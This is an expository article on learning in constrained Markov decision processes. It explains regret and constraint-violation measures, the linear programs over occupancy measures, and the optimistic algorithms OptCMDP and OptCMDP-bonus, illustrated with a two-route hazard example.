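# Optimism in the face of uncertainty for constrained Markov decision processes: regret and constraint violation guarantees

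## The problem and its measures of success

A Markov decision process is a model of decisions made one after another when the outcomes are partly random. At each step, a decision-maker, called the agent, is in some state. It chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well in such a process without knowing those probabilities in advance. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs. The agent tries to maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit.

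The limit is useful when a single number cannot capture everything that matters. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a wireless system whose average radiated power must stay low to protect its users' health, and an autonomous vehicle that must not brake or accelerate so often that its passengers suffer. A designer could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward, but would then need to know the right weight, and a limit is often easier to state.

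Learning makes the problem harder because an agent that does not know the process has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of these actions will break the limit. Much of the theory uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent plans as if the most favourable model consistent with its data were true. The theorems bound both the reward that the agent loses while it learns and the amount by which it exceeds the limit.

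### The model

In the episodic, finite version of the problem the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and every episode begins in the same state $s_1$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ yields a reward with mean $r_h(s,a)$ and a cost with mean $c_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each step and state, the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of choosing each action. Its value function is the reward it can expect from a given state and step until the end of the episode:

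$$V^{\pi}_{r,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}(s_{h'},a_{h'}) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big].$$

Write $V_r^{\pi}$ for the value from the start of the episode, and $V_c^{\pi}$ for the same expectation with costs in place of rewards. The planning problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $\pi^{*}$ denotes a policy that solves the problem. With several constraints, each has its own cost function and limit.

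Sign conventions differ between papers. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, minimise a main cost while constraining other costs. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, maximise a reward while keeping "constraint rewards" above their thresholds. Changing the sign and shifting the threshold converts either form into the one above.

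A small example shows most of what is unusual about these problems. An agent makes the same trip in every episode and picks one of two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 1, but with probability $p = 0.2$, which the agent does not know, it leads to a hazard with a cost of 1. The slow route earns nothing, and the agent knows it has no hazard. The limit on expected cost is $\tau = 0.1$. As a CMDP, the trip has two steps. The agent chooses a route at a junction, then arrives in either a hazard state or a clear one.

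An agent that takes the fast route with probability $x$ has expected reward $x$ and expected cost $0.2x$. The cost limit of 0.1 requires $x \le 0.5$, so the best policy takes the fast route half the time and earns 0.5. Neither pure choice does as well, because always taking the fast route has a cost of 0.2, twice the limit, and always taking the slow route earns 0.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

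To solve a known CMDP in general, it helps to describe a policy by where it goes instead of by what it does. The occupancy measure $q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so both are linear in $q$, although neither is linear in the policy itself. Efroni and colleagues, following Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, write the planning problem as a linear program. With a reward to maximise it reads

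$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le \tau, \\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } h = 2,\dots,H, \\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a) = 1 \text{ if } s = s_1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second constraint is a conservation law requiring the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of having moved into it from the previous step. Any $q$ that satisfies these conditions is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi_h(a \mid s) = q_h(s,a) / \sum_b q_h(s,b)$. Where the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches $s$ at step $h$, so any action probabilities work there. The program has $SAH$ variables, and standard solvers can solve it in polynomial time.

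In the two-route example, the unknowns at the first step are $q_1(\text{fast})$ and $q_1(\text{slow})$, which sum to 1. By conservation, the probability of being in the hazard state at the second step is $0.2\,q_1(\text{fast})$. The cost constraint limits this probability to at most 0.1, and the solution is $q_1(\text{fast}) = 0.5$.

A policy with memory, such as one that drives more carefully after high costs early on, can do no better than a memoryless policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof for discounted problems, where later rewards count for less. Applying the division above to any policy's occupancy measure gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected cost. The same argument works step by step over a finite horizon, provided the policy may depend on the step $h$.

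### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a cost limit can make randomization necessary. The occupancy measures form a convex set with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, so without the cost constraint some deterministic policy is optimal. The constraint cuts the set and creates new corners along the cut, each on an edge between two deterministic policies. The half-and-half policy in the example is at such a corner, on the edge between "always fast" and "always slow".

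*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) showed that a feasible discounted problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that does not randomise. With one constraint, it is therefore enough to randomise between two actions in a single state.

Randomising can still be undesirable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that accountability and explainability suffer when chance decides what a customer sees or what a car does. But allowing only deterministic policies can reduce the reward by as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy, and it makes the computation intractable. The same post shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a pair of constraints is NP-hard, by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network visits every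 point exactly once. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one constraint.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

The usual way to solve a Markov decision process is backward induction, which finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the beginning. It relies on Bellman's principle that a policy optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This principle no longer holds when the expected cost of the whole episode is limited, because the cost allowed after reaching one state then depends on the cost incurred in trajectories that never reach it.

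*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. The agent maximises long-run average reward but may spend at most 0.125 of the time in bad states. From the starting state, the process moves with probability one half into a region where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where the agent chooses between action $a$, worth \$10 a step, and action $b$, worth \$20 a step with 0.1 of the time in bad states. Considered from $y$ alone, $b$ is within the limit and pays more, but from the starting state it gives $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit. The right action at $y$ therefore depends on the bad states in the other region, even though the process can no longer enter that region once it has reached $y$.

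Chong and colleagues repair the principle by updating the constraint at each state. The unlucky branch has used more than its share, so the remaining limit at $y$ is 0.05 instead of 0.125, and the original policy is optimal for that tighter problem. This saves the principle in a sense, but backward induction still doesn't work, because the remaining limit at a state depends on what the optimal policy does everywhere else, which the induction was supposed to find. Haviv drew the harsher conclusion that the form of the constraint is at fault. His view is hard to dismiss entirely, because most people would not choose $a$ at $y$ if they had started there.

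For the same reason, no single policy is best from every starting point. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with two states, and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) works through a version of the same process. In the left state, the agent can stay, with no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Suppose that only the first step counts and that expected cost must not exceed 0. The best action in the left state then depends on how often the process starts there. If it always starts there, the agent has to stay. If it starts there half the time, the agent can always move right, because the negative cost from the other starts offsets the cost of moving. If it starts there three quarters of the time, the agent should move right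 from the left state one time in three.

Most algorithms for CMDPs either solve a linear program or weight the cost by a Lagrange multiplier, which they adjust as they go.

### What the learner knows and sees

A planner that knows $P$, $r$ and $c$ only has to solve the program. The learner knows the states, the actions, the episode length and the limit $\tau$, but in the setting of Efroni and colleagues it does not know the transition probabilities or the mean rewards and costs. It commits to a policy $\pi_k$ before each episode $k$, then follows it for $H$ steps and observes the state, action, reward and cost at each step. It learns nothing directly about actions it did not take. In the two-route example, an agent that stays on the slow route never learns $p$.

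The agent also never observes $V_c^{\pi_k}$, the expected cost that the constraint limits. A single trip on the fast route has a cost of 0 or 1, so the agent has to infer the expected cost of 0.2 from many trips.

### Regret and violation

The standard yardstick for reward is the objective regret, the reward lost over all episodes relative to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The matching yardstick for cost is the signed violation, the sum of cost minus limit:

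$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^{*}} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Viol}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau\big).$$

Researchers want both regret and constraint violation to grow sublinearly, or more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, so that their averages per episode tend to zero. For instance, if regret is proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, the average regret per episode is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

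Unlike regret in an unconstrained problem, the terms of these sums can be negative. A policy that breaks the limit may earn more than $\pi^{*}$, and a very cautious policy undershoots the limit. Good and bad episodes can then cancel. The positive versions rule this out by counting only the excesses. With $[x]_+ = \max\{0,x\}$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_r^{\pi^{*}} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big]_+, \qquad \mathrm{Viol}_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau\big]_+.$$

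Papers often call the signed quantities "weak" and the positive ones "strong". A bound on a positive quantity also bounds its signed counterpart, but the converse does not hold.

In the two-route example, suppose the agent alternates between "always fast" and "always slow" for 100 episodes. In each fast episode, it earns 0.5 more than the best policy and exceeds the limit by 0.1. In each slow episode, it earns 0.5 less and stays 0.1 below the limit. Signed regret and signed violation are therefore both 0. The positive regret comes from the 50 slow episodes and is $50 \times 0.5 = 25$, while the positive violation comes from the 50 fast episodes and is $50 \times 0.1 = 5$.

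| Behaviour over 100 episodes | Signed regret | Positive regret | Signed violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability ½ every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate fast and slow | 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Always slow | 50 | 50 | −10 | 0 |
| Always fast | −50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agents in the first two rows both take the fast route about 50 times in 100 and meet the hazard 10 times on average. If only the total over the hundred days matters, as it might for a monthly energy budget, the signed measure is adequate. It also gives a guarantee for the policy that picks one of the agent's 100 policies at random and plays it. For the alternating agent, this is exactly the optimal half-and-half policy. But the signed measure gives no guarantee for any given episode. If each trip carries a different passenger, those who travel on fast days face twice the permitted risk, and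 the extra caution on slow days does nothing for them. Müller and colleagues give the example that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for having hit a wall in this one. They also report that this cancellation occurs in their own simulations of existing algorithms.

The positive violation limits how many episodes can exceed the constraint by a given amount. If it totals 100 over 10,000 episodes, at most 1,000 of them can have exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. It does not determine which episodes those are, though in practice one would expect them early, when the agent has the least data.

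Zero violation is the strictest of these standards. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a small $\delta$ chosen in advance, the policy played in every episode has true expected cost within the limit ($V_c^{\pi_k} \le \tau$ for all $k$). Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, call this safe exploration and distinguish it from two weaker guarantees common in the literature, an average violation of at most some small $\varepsilon$ and an average violation of zero. The alternating agent achieves zero average violation, so "zero constraint violation" in a paper may mean only this weaker guarantee. Under the strict standard the two kinds of regret coincide, because no policy within the limit has higher expected reward than $\pi^{*}$. The strict standard also requires the agent to know a safe policy at the start,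 since it has no data for checking its first one.

Many of the bounds depend on the Slater gap, named after a standard condition in convex optimisation. If some policy has expected cost $c_0$ strictly below the limit $\tau$, its Slater gap is $\zeta = \tau - c_0$. In the two-route example, "always slow" has expected cost 0, so $\zeta = 0.1$. The regret bound of Bura and colleagues has this gap in the denominator, so halving the gap doubles the bound. Efroni and colleagues use $\rho$ for the reward that the strictly safe policy gives up divided by its Slater gap, though the symbol is easily mistaken for the gap itself. In the example, $\rho = 0.5/0.1 = 5$.

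### What an expected-cost limit promises

All of these measures, including zero violation, concern expected cost. Bura and colleagues define a "safe policy" as one whose expected cumulative cost is within the limit, which is standard but weaker than the everyday meaning of "safe". An agent that plays the half-and-half policy from the first day has zero violation, but each day it still meets the hazard with probability 0.1, and the cost of that day is then 1, ten times the limit. The chance that it gets through 100 days without meeting the hazard is about 1 in 38,000. The phrase "with high probability" in the definition covers only the risk that the agent has misjudged the process, so the randomness of a single run is an additional risk.

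How far a single episode can exceed a limit on expected damage depends on the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) studies a process where the agent can go left repeatedly, each time gaining one unit of reward and suffering one unit of damage, or go right and stop. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$, this probability is five in six, and roughly a third of episodes end with more than 5 units of damage. A policy that must respect the limit with certainty goes left exactly five times and then stops, which gives the same average reward.

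In some problems, a limit on expected cost also limits a probability. If the cost marks a hazard that can occur at most once per episode, the expected cost equals the probability of the hazard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this to express a limit on the chance of an accident as a CMDP. The two-route example is of this kind, so $\tau = 0.1$ means a 10 per cent chance of hazard per trip. If unsafe states can recur, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the probability of ever being unsafe, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost function on this, since holding the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ keeps the whole run safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. However, a policy can meet a limit on the probability and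 still exceed the same limit on the expected number. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe region once in a hundred episodes and stays there for ten steps is safe in 99 per cent of episodes, but its expected count is 0.1, so a limit of 0.01 would exclude it.

Some formulations are stricter. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ones, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, limits on expected cost at every step, and limits on total cost that must hold with probability one. The last would rule out the fast route, since any use of it carries some chance of a cost above 0.1. Limits on expected total cost are popular largely because they have the same form as the reward and so fit into the linear program. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports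 that every other type of constraint remains computationally hard even when the policy may randomise. This is a good reason to study expected-cost limits, but it doesn't show that passengers care about the average cost.

### Optimism without constraints

The learning algorithms for CMDPs extend methods for the unconstrained problem, in particular UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. UCRL2 keeps a confidence set of all the transition probabilities and mean rewards consistent with the data so far, at a stated probability of error. It picks the model in the set with the highest achievable reward, computes a (nearly) optimal policy for that model, and follows it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Then it rebuilds the set and plans again. In the finite-horizon version in *Mathematical methods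 of reinforcement learning* (2026), the transition probabilities of a pair visited $n$ times may differ from their observed frequencies by at most $4\sqrt{S\log(SAHK/\delta)/n}$ in total. As long as the true model lies in the set, the value of the optimistic plan is at least the true optimum, so the regret of an episode is at most the difference between the plan's value and what the same policy actually earns. This difference can be large only if the agent visits pairs whose estimates are still uncertain, and each visit reduces that uncertainty. Jaksch and colleagues proved a regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, over $T$ steps without resets, where the diameter $D$ is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states hardest to connect. They also showed that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in general. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement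 Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) has since closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. To adapt the method to CMDPs, Efroni and colleagues add the costs to the confidence set and search it with an extended form of the linear program.

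## How an optimistic algorithm chooses its policy

OptCMDP, the first algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, adapts UCRL2 to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which have cost limits. Before every episode, it considers all the CMDPs still consistent with its data and picks the model and policy that together give the most reward within those limits.

### From counts to a set of plausible models

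Let $n_h(s,a)$ be the number of earlier episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $n_h(s,a,s')$ the number of those in which it then moved to $s'$. The estimated transition probability is the observed frequency,

$$\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n_h(s,a,s')}{\max\{1,\, n_h(s,a)\}},$$

and the estimates $\hat r_h(s,a)$ and $\hat c_h(s,a)$ are the average reward and cost observed there. All of these change from episode to episode, but a further index would only clutter the formulas. OptCMDP keeps separate counts for each step because the process may behave differently at different steps. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, assume that it does not, so they can pool the counts from all steps.

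OptCMDP then puts an interval around each estimate. For rewards and costs it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its mean. With a single constraint, the radius of the interval is

$$\beta_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(12SAHK/\delta)}{\max\{1,\,n_h(s,a)\}}}.$$

For transition probabilities it uses an empirical version of Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance. Writing $L = \ln(6SAHK/\delta)$ and $n$ for $\max\{1, n_h(s,a)\}$, the radius is

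$$\beta^P_h(s,a,s') = 2\sqrt{\frac{\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n}.$$

Using the variance makes the intervals narrower because most next states are unlikely. When $n$ is large, the interval around a probability of 0.01 is about a fifth as wide as the interval around 0.5. Over all next states, the Bernstein radii add up to order $\sqrt{S/n}$ (ignoring logarithms), whereas Hoeffding radii would add up to order $S/\sqrt{n}$.

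The logarithms make the intervals wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they all contain their true values for every state, action and step throughout the $K$ episodes. For a pair the agent has never tried, the radius is greater than 1, so any distribution over next states is still plausible.

### Choosing a policy and a model together

The confidence set $\mathcal{M}$ consists of all the CMDPs whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities lie in their intervals. Write $V_r^{\pi}(P')$ for the expected reward of $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P'$, and similarly for cost. OptCMDP solves

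$$\max_{\pi,\;(r',c',P')\in\mathcal{M}} V_{r'}^{\pi}(P') \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c'}^{\pi}(P') \le \tau.$$

The best choice of rewards and costs is obvious. Raising a reward never lowers the value of any policy, and lowering a cost never makes the limit harder to meet, so the algorithm can use the ends of the intervals:

$$\tilde r_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \beta_h(s,a), \qquad \tilde c_h(s,a) = \hat c_h(s,a) - \beta_h(s,a).$$

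The transition probabilities are harder to choose optimistically, because a state with high rewards may also have high costs. Making that state more likely increases the expected reward but makes the constraint more difficult to satisfy. The planner has to use the same probabilities to compute both reward and cost, so it must search the set of plausible transition probabilities.

Efroni and colleagues generalise a notion of optimism that Shipra Agrawal and Nikhil Devanur developed for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. They require the true optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ to remain feasible in every episode, and the estimated value of every policy to be at least as favourable as its true value. The plan's estimated value is then at least the true optimum $V_r^{\pi^{*}}$, because $\pi^{*}$ is among the candidates and its estimated reward is no lower than its true reward.

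OptCMDP meets both requirements whenever the confidence intervals contain the true values. The true transition probabilities $P$ are then among those the planner can choose. Under $P$, with the rewards $\tilde r$ and the costs $\tilde c$, any policy's estimated reward is at least its true reward, and its estimated cost is at most its true cost. A policy that satisfies the true cost limit therefore satisfies the limit in at least one plausible model, so the planning problem has a solution in every episode if the true problem has one. The agent needs neither a safe starting policy nor a Slater gap. A planner that estimates costs pessimistically may find no acceptable policy in the early episodes.

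Bura and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy the limit in the model the planner picked but exceed it in reality.

### The extended linear program

When the transition probabilities are known, planning is a linear program in the occupancy measure $q$. If the probabilities are variables too, the program is no longer linear, because the conservation law then contains the product of $P'_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')$ and $q_{h-1}(s',a')$. Writing the problem in terms of the policy and the model doesn't make it linear either, because the probability of a path through the episode is then a product of about $2H$ variables.

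UCRL2 faces the same difficulty in the unconstrained setting. It handles it with extended value iteration, which works backwards from the end and picks the most favourable plausible transitions for each state-action pair. OptCMDP needs a different method because a limit on the cost of the whole episode rules out backward induction.

The solution is to treat the product itself as the unknown. Define

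$$z_h(s,a,s') = q_h(s,a)\,P'_h(s'\mid s,a),$$

the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$, takes action $a$ and moves to $s'$. Summing over the next state recovers $q_h(s,a)$. The condition that $P'_h(s'\mid s,a)$ lies within $\beta^P_h(s,a,s')$ of its estimate becomes linear after multiplying through by $q_h(s,a)$. The result is the extended linear program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{z\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde r_h(s,a)\\
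\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde c_h(s,a)\le\tau,\\
& \sum_{y,b} z_{h-1}(y,b,s) = \sum_{b,y} z_h(s,b,y)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h=2,\dots,H,\\
& \sum_{b,y} z_1(s,b,y) = 1 \text{ if } s=s_1,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\\
& z_h(s,a,s') \le \big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)+\beta^P_h(s,a,s')\big)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y),\\
& z_h(s,a,s') \ge \big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)-\beta^P_h(s,a,s')\big)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y).
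\end{aligned}
$$

The last two lines apply to every $h$, $s$, $a$ and $s'$. The estimates and radii are constants when the agent plans, so every line is linear in $z$. The first three constraints are those of the ordinary program rewritten for $z$, and the last two keep the model inside the confidence set.

Two divisions recover the policy and the model from the solution:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{s'} z_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_{b,s'} z_h(s,b,s')},\qquad \tilde P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{z_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_y z_h(s,a,y)}.$$

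If a denominator is zero because the plan never reaches a state, any action probabilities will do there, and if it is zero because the plan never uses a state-action pair, any plausible transition probabilities will do. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a uniform policy at states the plan never reaches.

The same paper explains why the recovered model belongs to the confidence set. For each pair, the constraints force the recovered probabilities to sum to 1 and stay inside their intervals. Since the intervals for one pair do not depend on those for another, the planner can combine the probabilities for all pairs into a single model. Induction over the steps then shows that the recovered policy, played in this model, visits each state with the probability given by $z$. This method would not work for a confidence set that limited the total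 error across several pairs, because each pair's probabilities are multiplied by a different $q_h(s,a)$. It does allow the set for a single pair to have other shapes. Efroni and colleagues note that Aviv Rosenberg and Yishay Mansour had already written such a program for sets that limit the summed error over next states, the kind UCRL2 uses.

The drawback of the extended program is its size. It has one variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state, so it has $S^2AH$ variables and a number of constraints of the same order. For 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is two million variables, compared with 20,000 when the model is known, and OptCMDP solves a new program before every episode. Bura and colleagues still solve an extended program, with pessimistic costs in place of $\tilde c$, and so does *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

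### The two routes under optimism

In the two-route example, where $p=0.2$ and $\tau=0.1$, suppose that the agent's estimate of $p$ happens to be exactly right, that its interval is $0.2\pm\beta$, and that it knows everything else. The program then has three unknowns that matter: the probability $z(\text{fast},\text{hazard})$ of going fast and meeting the hazard, the probability $z(\text{fast},\text{clear})$ of going fast and not meeting it, and the probability of going slow. Let $x$ be the sum of the first two, which is the probability of going fast. The planner maximises $x$ subject to

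$$z(\text{fast},\text{hazard})\le 0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z(\text{fast},\text{hazard})\ge(0.2-\beta)\,x.$$

The most favourable model has $\tilde p = 0.2-\beta$. As long as $\beta$ is below 0.2, the planner chooses

$$x=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{0.1}{0.2-\beta}\Big\}.$$

(With a wider interval the hazard might not exist at all, and the agent always goes fast.)

At $\beta=0.1$, the agent plans as if the hazard had probability 0.1. Always going fast would then have an expected cost of exactly 0.1, which is within the limit, so the agent always goes fast. The true expected cost is 0.2, twice the limit. Hoeffding's inequality with a 5 per cent chance of error gives a radius of 0.1 after $\ln(2/0.05)/(2\times 0.1^2)$ trips, or about 185. If the estimate stays at 0.2, the agent takes the fast route on all of those trips and can expect to meet the hazard 37 times, compared with 18 or 19 times under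 the optimal half-and-half policy.

At $\beta=0.05$, after about 740 fast trips, the agent plans with $\tilde p=0.15$ and goes fast two thirds of the time. Its true expected cost is $0.2\times\tfrac23$, or 0.133. Only by exceeding the limit can it earn 0.67 per trip, since the best policy within the limit earns 0.5. Below $\beta=0.1$, the excess over the limit is $0.1\beta/(0.2-\beta)$. This is roughly $\beta/2$ for small $\beta$, so the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the interval.

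The count of 185 understates the number of fast trips OptCMDP needs, because it comes from a single interval checked once. OptCMDP's intervals have to hold for every pair and every episode. Using its Bernstein formula with three states, two actions, two steps, $K=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius shrinks to 0.1 only after about 2,300 fast trips.

The agent thus uses the dangerous route most when it knows least about the danger. A passenger on an early trip would want the opposite, but this behaviour helps the agent learn, because only fast trips provide information about $p$.

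The same thing happens in simulation. Bura and colleagues, who report that they were the first to implement OptCMDP, tested it in one experiment on a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. In each of ten steps, the agent chooses a fast or slow connection, trying to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast connection at most five times on average. Averaged over 20 runs, OptCMDP's regret began growing at order $\sqrt K$ sooner than the regret of algorithms designed to stay within the limit, but OptCMDP violated the limit significantly while learning.

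### One model and a bonus

Efroni and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative, OptCMDP-bonus, which makes no search over models. It plans with the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$ as they stand and puts all the optimism into the rewards and costs. The exploration bonus for a pair is

$$b_h(s,a)=\beta_h(s,a)+H\sum_{s'}\beta^P_h(s,a,s'),$$

and the algorithm adds it to the estimated reward and subtracts it from the estimated cost:

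$$\tilde r_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+b_h(s,a),\qquad \tilde c_h(s,a)=\hat c_h(s,a)-b_h(s,a).$$

The remaining problem is a single known CMDP, which the ordinary linear program solves. This program has on the order of $SAH$ variables and constraints, a factor of $S$ fewer than the extended program.

The first part of the bonus covers errors in the estimated reward or cost, and the second covers errors in the transition probabilities. An error in those probabilities shifts some weight from one next state to another. Since the reward still to come from any state is between 0 and $H$, the shift changes the expected value by at most $H$ times the summed errors. A standard identity, the value difference lemma, adds up these effects over the episode:

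$$V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}(\hat P)-V_r^{\pi}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\tilde r_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h-P_h\big)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V^{\pi}_{r,h+1}(s')\Big)\Big].$$

When the intervals hold, $\tilde r_h-r_h$ is at least $H\sum_{s'}\beta^P_h$, and the inner sum is at least $-H\sum_{s'}\beta^P_h$. Every term is therefore non-negative, so the estimated reward of every policy is at least its true reward. By the same argument with the signs reversed, the estimated cost is at most the true cost. Both requirements are met, and $\pi^{*}$ is again always feasible.

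*A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with problems without constraints, but in its terms, OptCMDP is model-optimistic and OptCMDP-bonus is value-optimistic.

Brantley and colleagues independently developed a similar planner, ConRL, with a smaller bonus. They noticed that optimism requires a favourable estimate of only one policy, $\pi^{*}$. The true value function of $\pi^{*}$ does not depend on the agent's data, so they could apply a concentration inequality directly to its average over the observed next states, instead of bounding $S$ separate probabilities and adding up the errors. As a result, their bonus depends on the number of states only through a logarithm, whereas the sum in OptCMDP-bonus can grow with $\sqrt S$.

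*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses a finer bonus. Its main term depends on how much the estimated value varies between the possible next states, so a state-action pair whose next states are all about equally good gets a small bonus.

### Estimates outside the natural range

The bonus is often larger than needed. The two-route example has two steps and two possible next states, each with radius $\beta$, so the bonus on the fast route is $2\times(\beta+\beta)=4\beta$, but an error of $\beta$ in $p$ changes the expected cost by only $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, OptCMDP-bonus estimates the cost of a fast trip as $0.2-0.4=-0.2$ and its reward as 1.4, although no trip can have a negative cost or earn more than 1. The agent takes the fast route every time until $\beta$ falls below 0.025 and the estimated cost, $0.2-4\beta$, rises above 0.1.

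| Radius $\beta$ | Fast trips needed (about) | OptCMDP: probability of going fast | OptCMDP: true cost | OptCMDP-bonus: probability of going fast | OptCMDP-bonus: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 740 | 0.67 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.025 | 2,950 | 0.57 | 0.114 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 18,400 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 0.63 | 0.125 |

In larger problems the estimates can fall far outside the possible range. Efroni and colleagues calculate that the estimated cost of an episode can be as low as about $-\sqrt{S}H^2$. With 100 states and 20 steps this is −4,000, although the true cost lies between 0 and 20. Estimated rewards can be too high by a similar amount. The negative costs are especially harmful in a constrained problem because the limit applies to the total cost. If a plan passes through a little-known part of the process, a large negative estimate there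 can offset the well-known costs of its other actions, so the plan can appear to meet the limit when it does not. The leading term of the regret bound, of order $\sqrt K$, is still the same as for OptCMDP, but the overshoot makes the part that does not grow with $K$ much larger.

Without constraints there is a simple remedy. The planner computes values backwards from the last step, and whenever an estimated value falls outside the possible range, it moves the value back to the edge. For costs, this means

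$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\ \tilde c_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big\},$$

where $Q_h(s,a)$ is the estimated cost from step $h$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the estimated cost from the next state. *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this truncation, also known as clipping, as the usual device and notes that it works for value iteration with finitely many states.

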